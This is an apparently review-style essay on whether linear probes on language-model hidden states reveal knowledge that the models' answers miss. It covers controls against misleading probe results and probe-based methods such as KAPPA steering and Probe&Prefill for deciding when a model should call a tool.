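A probe can beat a model's answers even when the output scores contain all the information needed to answer correctly, though many studies infer from such a gap that the output layer discards information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a short counterexample. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state equal Z. The logit for class 0 is always 0 and the logit for class 1 is Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so the model always picks class 0. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of the model's errors, but the class 1 logit also determines Z, and adding 1.5 to it would fix every answer. The relevant test for lost information therefore compares a decoder that reads the hidden state with one that reads the output scores.

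Ravulapalli and Chadha ran that comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks and then, after some distracting text, asked for the task of one name. At the final checkpoint the model got 193 test trials wrong. On those trials, a decoder of the last hidden state was right 14 per cent of the time and a decoder of the logits 18 per cent, with nearly the same log loss. The comparison therefore showed no sign that the output layer had lost information. But the test is weak because it had only 20 training examples per class and used new prompt wording at test time, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of information.

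Stronger evidence for a missed direction comes from speech models. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five of them whether recordings by actors sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. On the same recordings they measured the accuracy of the spoken-language model's answer, of the best linear rule on its four option scores, and of the best linear rule on its hidden state. The difference between the answer and the rule on the scores is what a better decision rule could recover. Whatever the hidden-state rule adds beyond that is what the output direction misses. Both losses were present in all ten combinations of model and speech collection, in very different proportions:

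| Model, on the CREMA-D recordings | Model's answer | Best rule on option scores | Best rule on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Qwen2-Audio mostly needs a better decision rule. Phi-4-MM is the clearest example so far of a model that needs a head, since even the best rule applied to its scores gives an accuracy not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Peng and Nuchged also tried a correction that needs no labels. It averages the model's option probabilities over a batch of recordings and lowers the scores of the options with high averages. Accuracy rose by between 1 and 14 points in all ten combinations, but by only 4 points for Phi-4-MM on these recordings.

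They then checked whether the model used the information missing from its option scores. They took two recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the hidden state from one to the other. Copying the part that lies along the answer directions changed up to 36 per cent more answers than copying a random part of the same size. Copying the emotion-bearing part outside those directions changed at most about 2 per cent more than the random copy. A head can still use this information even if the rest of the network hardly does, but the result makes it doubtful that the model had reached a verdict and then failed to express it.

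Questions about cause and effect may be another example. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used 80 items whose text contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, yes-or-no accuracy was between 35 and 53 per cent, while a linear probe was right on at least 96.9 per cent of items. Platt scaling left the errors largely in place, which suggests that the threshold was not the main problem. But when Qwen2.5-7B instead chose between options A and B, each stating one direction of causation, its accuracy was 98.8 per cent, so for these questions a new prompt does as well as a head. The probe's score should also be discounted somewhat, because Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it predicts is partly confounded with the form of the question, and probes fitted to one wording averaged only 67 per cent on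 others.

Open questions are harder to fit into the scheme because they have no single threshold. The first token of the right answer has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual questions of this kind and split the margin between the correct token a and its strongest rival r into two parts:

margin = (b_a − b_r) + (c_a − c_r)

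Here b is the score a token gets from the average hidden state over all questions, and c is what the particular question adds. The b terms partly follow word frequency, so a common wrong name can start with a higher score than a rare correct one. This difference in b resembles the offset in a yes-or-no question, but it varies between pairs of tokens. Removing the frequency component from the hidden state changed which tokens ranked first, but the new top token was seldom correct. Raising the correct token's support to the level typical of the model's successful answers recovered the first token in most failures for most models, though most of the full answers were still wrong. That edit requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is useful for locating the fault but not for fixing it.

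### Realigning the answer with a probe

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, try to make the model give the answer that a probe finds. They train two linear probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the knowledge probe was about 20 points more accurate than the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On tests of academic knowledge, its lead was at most 3.4 points and usually close to zero.

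Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's, and makes the smallest change that achieves this. If p and k are the scores of the prediction and knowledge probes for the current state h, and P is the matrix of the prediction probe's weights, the new state is

h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(k − p)

In the toy example of a missed direction, one invalid item had the state (5.2, −0.8). Let the prediction probe read the first number and the knowledge probe the second. Then p is 5.2, k is −0.8, and the new state is (−0.8, −0.8). The margin is now negative and the answer changes to NO. In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiply k by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect, and apply the change at one, three or six neighbouring layers. With six layers the results were as follows (BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age, and GSM8K consists of school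 mathematics problems, here with four options):

| Benchmark and model | Model's answer | After KAPPA | Knowledge probe's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| BBQ-Age, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
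| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

The last column shows the accuracy a control head would achieve. It matches or beats KAPPA in every row, in one case by 16 points, without changing the model's computation. For multiple-choice questions, reading the probe and ignoring the model's answer is therefore simpler and at least as accurate. Writing the correction back into the model makes more sense for free text, where a classifier has no fixed options to choose from, but the effect there was small. With Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent and lowered it on GSM8K from 91.6 to 90.7 per cent.

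Villuri and colleagues ask how much of this gap a correction to the output scores would have closed. To counter simple letter bias, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one in which the model's choices were most evenly spread. KAPPA also acts mainly along directions 65 to 70 degrees away from those that set the scores of the answer letters. But Park and colleagues compare it with a fixed steering vector and a method that contrasts the scores of different layers. Neither fits an offset to the option scores, so the question remains open.

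An offset would probably not have been enough on BBQ. About half of its questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, but Llama-3.1-8B chose that option in only 13 to 27 per cent of cases. If "undetermined" appears under different letters in different questions, no fixed correction to the letters A, B and C can remove this bias against one kind of answer, but a probe can learn to correct it.

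### When the verdict is missing

The GSM8K rows show a different kind of failure. Qwen2.5-7B got 47.8 per cent when it had to pick an option straight away, and the best linear probe on its hidden states got only 50.3 per cent. When the model could work through the problem in free text, it got 91.6 per cent. It can evidently solve these problems, but when it had to choose immediately, its hidden states mostly did not contain the solution in a form that a linear probe could use.

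Villuri and colleagues built a second task to check that their measurements can return a negative result. The prompt describes an ant's path on a grid, such as three units left and then two units up, and proposes a final position. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not show whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, margin AUROC was 0.54 and probe AUROC was 0.58, so neither a threshold nor a linear head would help much. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. This is the closest result to a missed direction in the experiments with this model, but a head with an AUROC of 0.70 would still make many mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, mainly had a threshold problem on the maze task, and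 correcting the threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 per cent.

More computation can supply the missing verdict, and the usual way to add it is to let the model write out its reasoning. On the logic problems, up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning took Qwen3-0.6B to 90.2 per cent, compared with the 81 per cent that a fitted cut-off or worked examples could reach. *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect for much larger models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. Each model chose an answer in two ways: from the scores of the option letters after a single pass over the prompt, and after written reasoning. On three sets of tasks with dates and amounts, accuracy for all three models was between 56 and 66 per cent with a single pass and between 98 and 100 per cent with reasoning.

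These tasks include counting business days across a holiday, working out a filing deadline, and checking whether a purchase with a discount and shipping stays within a budget. The single-pass errors were mostly off by only a day or a few dollars, which suggests that one pass completes part of the calculation. For the 31-billion-parameter model, Gemma-4-31B, reasoning corrected 62 of 161 answers and made no correct answer wrong. The near-perfect scores with reasoning may be slightly inflated, because one language model wrote the tasks and they were kept only if a second model agreed with the intended answer, which would remove items on which capable models disagree. That selection can't explain single-pass accuracy of about 60 per cent.

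Chen and colleagues say only that the models they trained for single-pass decisions don't perform these calculations reliably, not that such decisions have an architectural limit here. A probe on the hidden states would show whether they contain some results that never reach the answer, though the GSM8K and maze figures give little reason to expect many.

Written reasoning helps only on some tasks. With Gemma-4-31B, it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and logic from 81.4 to 87.2 per cent, but lowered accuracy on judging whether one text supports another from 80.8 to 76.7 per cent. On the second task, the model became too literal. For example, human annotators accepted that someone who "seemed tongue-tied" couldn't speak, but the model no longer did once it reasoned in writing. Reasoning also lowered results on graded quality ratings by 1.6 points. It takes far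 longer than reading off a score. Where it corrected a wrong answer, the median length was 1,104 generated tokens, about twice as many as on items the model got right both with and without reasoning.

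## Whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or learns the task itself

A model can give a wrong answer while a probe on its hidden states finds the right one. These two measurements alone don't show that the model knew the right answer, though papers on probes often conclude that it did. With enough labelled examples, the probe may have learned to do part of the task itself, or it may have picked up something that tends to accompany right answers, such as an easy question.

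Saying that a model "knew" an answer can also mean three different things. The answer is decodable if a classifier trained on some cases can extract it from the model's hidden states on other cases. The model uses the decoded information if changing that information changes what the model does. The information is useful to an engineer if a system that acts on it does better than one that relies on signals that are easier to obtain. A control head only needs the information to be useful, but most experiments test whether it is decodable.

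### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the most careful case for hidden knowledge. They define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. For one question, take every pair of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer b. Then

K = (number of pairs in which a scores higher than b) / (number of pairs)

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

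The researchers tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and a judge model marked them. The researchers added the reference answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe, trained on about 2,000 other questions, that read the model's hidden state after the model had processed the question and one candidate answer. The internal score had a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, 14 per cent higher for Llama-3-8B and 57 per cent higher for Gemma-2-9B.

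One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. There are two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability Gemma assigns to each one orders three pairs correctly. Ranking them by the probability of "True" when Gemma is asked whether each answer is true orders five correctly, and ranking them by the probe's score orders all eight correctly. But the probe's highest score, for Volvo Buses, is only 0.465, so a program that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six.

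Correctly ranking answers to the same question is better evidence that a probe reads the model's knowledge than correctly classifying single statements is. A probe may correctly classify a statement as false because the hidden state reflects uncertainty, and evidence that one answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. The question's difficulty can't help the probe rank the answers, because it is the same for all of them.

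In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random order puts the right answer first one time in five when there are four wrong candidates. The right answer was also added to the list, while the model produced all the other candidates, so it may differ from them in ways unrelated to truth. A more basic limit is that the probe is given the hidden state only after the model has read the answer. The experiment therefore shows something like a person recognising a name on a list, which they may do without being able to recall it. It leaves open whether the right answer was anywhere in the hidden states while the model was generating a wrong one.

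The practical gain was small. Picking the candidate with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while picking the most probable candidate gave 22.3 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but a head can't select an answer that the model never generates.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues had earlier found larger gains for some kinds of error. Their probe reads the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities. When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy hardly improved on questions the model usually got right, but it rose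 by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the samples showed no preference for the right answer. Because these groups are defined by how the model fails, the gain over a whole test is smaller.

A probe that detects a general signal of truth should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat a score computed from token probabilities alone. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. A probe trained on trivia has therefore probably learned much more about recalling facts than about truth in general.

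### Whether the model or the probe did the work

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the same kind of probe learns to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scored 95 per cent on a real task and 90 per cent on a control task, its high score on the real task would be weak evidence about what the model knows. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

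A simpler control trains the probe on shuffled labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this for probes that pick the best of several finished answers, where chance is 0.28. The probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.33 and 0.42, and the paper doesn't explain why they beat chance. The weakest real probe scored 0.40, which is 0.12 above chance but only 0.06 above its own shuffled control.

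Random labels show how much a probe can memorise, but not whether a probe trained on real labels has learned to solve the problem from information about the question. An example in the same paper shows how misleading this can be. The model answered logic questions with True, False or Unknown, and a probe on the question and the first 48 generated tokens learned to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7 per cent of the time and the model's actual choice 17.4 per cent of the time. About 88 per cent of the model's answers were correct, so the training labels mostly taught the probe to find the correct option. The result therefore doesn't show that the model knew the right option and stated another. The probe had learned about the question but almost nothing about the individual attempt. When two answers to the same question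 ended in different options, it matched each answer's own option only 54 per cent of the time, which is compatible with chance.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a task where the answer is in the prompt. The prompt sets KEY1 to one word, say apple, and KEY2 to another, say banana, with filler text after each. It then asks for KEY1. With 256 filler tokens that repeated the wrong word 12 times, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20 per cent of trials. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half the trials and tested it on the other half. On test trials where the model named a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer identified the right word 73.9 per cent of the time, against a chance level of about 2 per cent.

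That is the highest of four results. With 512 filler tokens, the probe found the right word in 39.0 per cent of such errors. In a variant where one key receives several values in turn and the question asks for the first, the figures were 35.4 and 12.4 per cent. All four are well above chance, so the final hidden state contained some information about the right word. It is less clear whether the model had connected that word with the question. In the published prompt templates, the question always asks for the value given first, so a probe could succeed by learning to extract the first value regardless of the question. Varying which key the prompt asks about would distinguish between the two explanations.

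Villuri and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their logic problems, where a probe on Qwen3-0.6B distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions. They removed the premises, or replaced them with those of another problem, and tested how well a probe still did, since one can't tell whether a conclusion follows without the right premises.

| Input to the model | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
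| Conclusion with another problem's premises | 0.828 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |

Much of the probe's success therefore comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds. Negating a sentence often makes it less plausible, and the probe scored 0.933 on negated conclusions without premises. But on invalid conclusions made by swapping roles within a sentence, which keeps the same words, it scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. There were only 46 such conclusions, but the gap is large.

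This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that the model had done some of the deduction. The probe's success depended on the premises and came only in the later layers. A linear classifier that could do the deduction itself should have relied less on the model's intermediate layers.

### Difficulty, length and visible mistakes

A probe can often predict whether an answer is right without solving the task. Villuri and colleagues found this with the more common experimental design, in which the model writes the conclusion itself and a probe predicts whether it is correct. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new kinds of problem, while the hidden-state probe reached 0.818. Combining the two added nothing. The models mostly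 failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so many errors could be detected from the visible text.

A probe that runs before the model answers can't use such clues, but it can detect that a question is hard. In the same experiment, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every early probe. Villuri and colleagues point out that the hidden states may still contain information about correctness. This design can't show whether they do, so they turned to a task where every answer is a single YES or NO.

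The experiments with looped models show how much a difficulty baseline can change a result. As described earlier, a probe on the first 48 tokens beat the model's token probabilities by a wide margin. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* repeats the test on 1,164 harder logic questions and adds six facts about each question, such as proof length, to the baseline.

| Predictor of a correct answer | AUROC |
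|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Hidden states add 0.153 to a baseline without the facts about the question, but 0.053 to one that includes them. The interval for the smaller gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. The baseline with the facts is stricter than a practical one because one of its six facts is which option is correct, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

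Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 such pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. The hidden states therefore contain information about the individual attempt. Part of that information seems to be how quickly the attempt reaches an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76 per cent of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier, and in 52 per cent of the others.

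The wording of an attempt also indicates its pace. A simple classifier based on weighted word counts, given the same question and 48 tokens, chose correctly in 75 per cent of the 73 pairs. The result also may not generalize. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53 per cent of pairs, and with another version of the model in 57 per cent. Both figures are compatible with chance.

### Whether the model uses the information

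Showing that a model uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) combines probes with activation patching, a common intervention that copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The models see a picture of up to eight cards that list costs, weights, colours and compatible items. With eight cards, a model has to choose three that fit the budgets and go together. Gemma-3-27B read every individual card correctly but chose a valid set in only 19.75 per cent of the eight-card cases.

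In four smaller models, probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a particular card belonged to the one valid set, with an AUROC between 0.685 and 0.729. Other probes, which predicted whether the model's choice would be valid, reached only 0.521 to 0.611. These scores could mean that the models had found the solution and then failed to give it. They could also come from partial information about single cards, since a cheap card in the required colour is more likely to belong to the valid set. Dai and colleagues decline to conclude that the models had solved the task internally.

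For the patching, they changed one card outside the solution so that it looked attractive but was incompatible with the others, and kept the cases that the model solved before the change but not after. They then reran the changed version, replacing the hidden states of the whole prompt at one layer with those from the original version. With four cards and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this restored a valid choice in 96 per cent of 99 cases at the first layer and 88 per cent at the 25th of 36 layers, but only 3 per cent at the 28th. States from an unrelated case restored no valid choices at the first layer.

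Replacing the states of the whole prompt at the first layer is almost the same as showing the model the original picture, so recovery there is unsurprising. Later layers are more informative because they show roughly how late in the network the prompt can still change the decision. However, because the copied states come from a run that succeeded, they can't show that the failed run contained a solution the model left unused.

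The interventions of Karim and colleagues have the same limit. They copied activations from prompts with neutral filler into prompts that repeated the wrong word. Some late attention layers moved the output towards the right word, and some late feed-forward layers moved it away. They also restated the correct value every 128 tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Restating the value is a very effective remedy, but it is weak evidence about hidden knowledge because it gives the model a fresh copy of the answer close to the question.

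A better test changes the decoded information within the failing run, or changes only that information between two matched runs. Peng and Nuchged come close to this in their speech-model experiments, where they found almost no effect outside the answer directions.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, apply the argument to tools. They count a tool as necessary for a given model if the model gets the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The models either called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3-8B mostly called the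 calculator when it didn't need it, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call it when it did.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict necessity and another to predict whether the model would make a call. The call was easy to decode on both sets of questions, but necessity was harder to decode on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. They repeated the analysis on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and counted the combinations of layer and token at which a probe's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the labels:

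| Llama-3.1-70B | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity probe | 86% | 40% |
| Call probe | 99% | 90% |

A long multiplication looks hard, but the wording of a factual question is a poor guide to whether a model can answer it. The necessity probe may therefore rely partly on how hard a question looks. Comparing it with a classifier that reads only the question would show how much.

Cheng and colleagues describe a gap between knowing and doing, based on two further results. The weight vectors of the two probes were nearly orthogonal in late layers at the last token. When the model's call disagreed with necessity, the necessity probe was usually right, so they conclude that most errors arise between recognition and action.

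Neither result is strong evidence that the model had recognised its need. Random directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually nearly orthogonal. The 70B model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. The reported values at the final layer are −0.018 and 0.026. The angle between two fitted probes may also be weak evidence of how the model's computation relates the two quantities. In some models, the directions were partly aligned in earlier layers and then separated, which is more informative.

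"Recognition" here means the output of a classifier that the researchers trained on necessity labels, and any accurate classifier would place most errors in the second stage. For Qwen3-8B on held-out arithmetic problems, the model's calls were wrong 41.6 per cent of the time, and decisions based on the probe were wrong 9.4 per cent of the time. The probe must therefore have been right in at least 77 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong (32.2 of the 41.6 points). The same would be true of an equally accurate classifier that had never seen a hidden state.

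Cheng and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction found by the call probe. Pushing hidden states along it corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of the wrong decisions, so the direction does influence behaviour. They acknowledge that the result for necessity is only correlational. Asking the models whether they needed a tool didn't help much. On arithmetic, their replies had a correlation of at most 0.23 with actual necessity, and Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need a tool for any TruthfulQA question.

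### Useful without being used

A separate program acts on a control head's score, so the score can be useful even if the rest of the model doesn't use the information behind it. For example, a probe that detected only difficulty could still help decide which questions to pass to a stronger model. A score can also add little when the model does use the information, as when a head reads the direction that controls tool calls and predicts only what the model is about to do anyway.

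Cheng and colleagues show that their necessity probe can improve decisions about calling tools. Their program forced a call when the probe predicted that a tool was necessary and blocked one otherwise. The table gives the share of decisions on held-out questions that did not match whether a tool was necessary. The never-call column is a baseline calculated from the share of all questions for which a tool was necessary.

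| Model and questions | Model decides | Never call | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The probe does best in every row, but for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would achieve most of the same improvement. The measure counts unnecessary and missing calls equally, although an unnecessary call mainly wastes time and a missing one can lead to a wrong answer. Without the calculator, every error is a missing call. A fair test of usefulness would therefore measure final accuracy and time, and would include the one-number threshold correction that worked on yes-or-no questions.

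A probe's usefulness also depends on when the program makes its decision and what other information it has by then. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the nearly finished reasoning helped decide which answers to withhold. When the system kept the 70 per cent of answers with the highest scores, 92.6 per cent of them were correct, compared with 88.4 per cent for a selector based on length and token probabilities. Probing was less useful for choosing one of four finished answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, a probe on the complete answers picked a right one 34 times. A selector that used only visible features did so 35 times, mainly by avoiding answers that had no readable result. An early probe added no measurable benefit once the system also had the level of agreement among several finished samples.

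None of seven ways of steering the model with directions derived from probes or training consistently improved its answers. The tests were small and mostly used directions from older probes, so they can't rule out that the model uses the information. They do show that a score can help a program select answers without helping it produce better ones.

### Controls for each claim

The controls check for ways these experiments could be misleading. A result that passes the control in one row of the table still has to pass those in the other rows for the same claim.

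| Claim | Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Test on questions and problem types that were not in the training data | The probe memorised examples |
| Decodable | Train the same probe on random or shuffled labels | The probe can fit almost anything |
| Decodable | Remove or exchange the part of the input that determines the answer | The probe responds to plausible wording |
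| Decodable | Add visible features and measures of difficulty to the baseline | The probe detects length, format or hard questions |
| Decodable | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | The probe detects difficulty that the baseline missed |
| Used | Change the decoded information, and compare with a random change of the same size | The information is present but has no effect |
| Useful | Compare with a fitted threshold, a text classifier and a fixed policy | A cheaper method does as well |
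| Useful | Measure the accuracy and cost of the whole system | The score improves but the outcomes don't |

Small mistakes in the set-up can defeat these controls. An earlier paper by the looped-model study's author reported inflated results for two reasons. Several examples came from the same source item, and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. Also, a probe that compared two answers was trained on them in random order but tested with the better answer always first, and it had learned to prefer the first position. Splitting the data by question and scoring each pair in both orders removed both errors.

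Bad labels are harder to detect. Villuri and colleagues at first labelled written conclusions by how many keywords they shared with the correct one. By that rule, 15.7 per cent were correct, but only 5.5 per cent were correct under the strict standard of two judge models. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and form, so a probe that detected those properties appeared to predict correctness. It still appeared to do so when tested on new kinds of problem, because those were labelled by the same rule.

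## Deciding whether to call a tool, ask or abstain

Models that have tools often call them needlessly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) distinguishes redundant calls, where the model already knows enough to answer, from irrelevant calls, where the tool can't help. Models also make the opposite mistake of answering wrongly without calling a tool. Cheng and colleagues found both kinds of error on arithmetic and factual questions.

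Part of a model's inclination to call tools comes from the role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates that surround the user's request in an agent's prompt. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that this surrounding text makes calling a tool the default. Changing a single verb in the request from "write" to "discuss" can reverse the decision by activating internal features that suppress the default. A general lean towards calling resembles the misplaced threshold on yes-or-no questions, so moving the cut-off for calling a tool might correct it without a control head.

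### From a score to an action

A head's score has no effect until a program acts on it. The most forceful method is a rule outside the model that makes or blocks the tool call regardless of what the model would have done. A weaker method is soft prefill, in which the program writes the first sentence of the model's reply. The model continues as though it had written that sentence, but it can still do the opposite of what it says. In a hard prefill, the program writes the opening characters of either a tool call or a final answer, and the model can only fill in the rest.

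Sun and colleagues built their method, Probe&Prefill, around the soft version. The probe described earlier gives a logit z at the end of the prompt, which the program turns into p = σ(z/2), an estimate of how likely the model is to need a tool. If p is below a threshold τ, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." With z = −1.2, for example, p is 0.35, so the program inserts the first sentence if τ is 0.5 and the second if τ is 0.3. Raising τ therefore reduces the number of calls. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but its rule and its results agree on this.)

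The best threshold depends on the drawbacks of a call. Suppose p is a calibrated probability that the model would fail alone, the tool gives a right answer with probability q, and making a call is as bad as losing a fraction c of a right answer. Calling is worth q − c and answering directly is worth 1 − p, so the program should call when p > 1 − q + c. With q = 0.95 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.1. Probe&Prefill divides z by 2, which flattens its probabilities, so a builder would have to find the threshold by testing values on held-out tasks. There is no reason to expect it to be 0.5.

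### Probe&Prefill on six models

Sun and colleagues tested the method on When2Tool, their own benchmark of 18 simulated tool environments. Some environments test calculation, from 20 + 20 to products of twelve-digit numbers. Some test knowledge, from the capital of France to the year of an invented treaty. Others test the ability to follow a procedure, from a one-line program to one with 20 rounds of dynamic programming. Fifteen environments need a single step, and three need a chain of three dependent steps. Each has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, the six models tested averaged 69 per cent correct on easy tasks, 54 per cent on medium and 16 per cent on hard.

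The probe was trained on 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model itself had failed it without tools. On 2,250 new single-step tasks, it predicted such failures with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. With only 90 training tasks, its AUROC was at least 0.81.

With τ at 0.5, the results on the single-step tasks were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill | Fewer calls |
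|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 | 34% |

On average, the models made 38 per cent fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The paper's headline figure is a 48 per cent reduction, but this seems to be a mistake, because the models made 0.48 fewer calls per task from an average of more than one.

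The average loss combines a loss of 9.8 points for the smaller Llama model with a gain of 5.2 for the larger one, so it isn't typical of any model. The Qwen results are a better guide to the probe's effect, and the Qwen models often do better with a lower threshold. At τ = 0.3, Qwen3-14B made 32 per cent fewer calls than it did by default, and its accuracy rose slightly, to 94.1 per cent.

### Prompts and written reasoning

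Across the six models, a prompt that described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly removed an average of 0.46 calls per task, about as many as the probe, but it lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The difference in accuracy comes mostly from which calls each method removes. On hard tasks, the prompt removed 0.35 calls per task and accuracy fell by 11.1 points, while the probe removed 0.24 and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

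Prompting did better on some individual models. With the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.4 per cent with 2,868 calls, better than its default on both measures. Neither form of prefill matched that. Asking for calls "only if necessary" changed little for most models.

Sun and colleagues also had the models reason in writing about whether they needed a tool before acting. The average result across all six models fell sharply because of a formatting failure in the two Llama models, which wrote that they would call a tool but then never produced a valid call. The accuracy of the 8B Llama model fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent.

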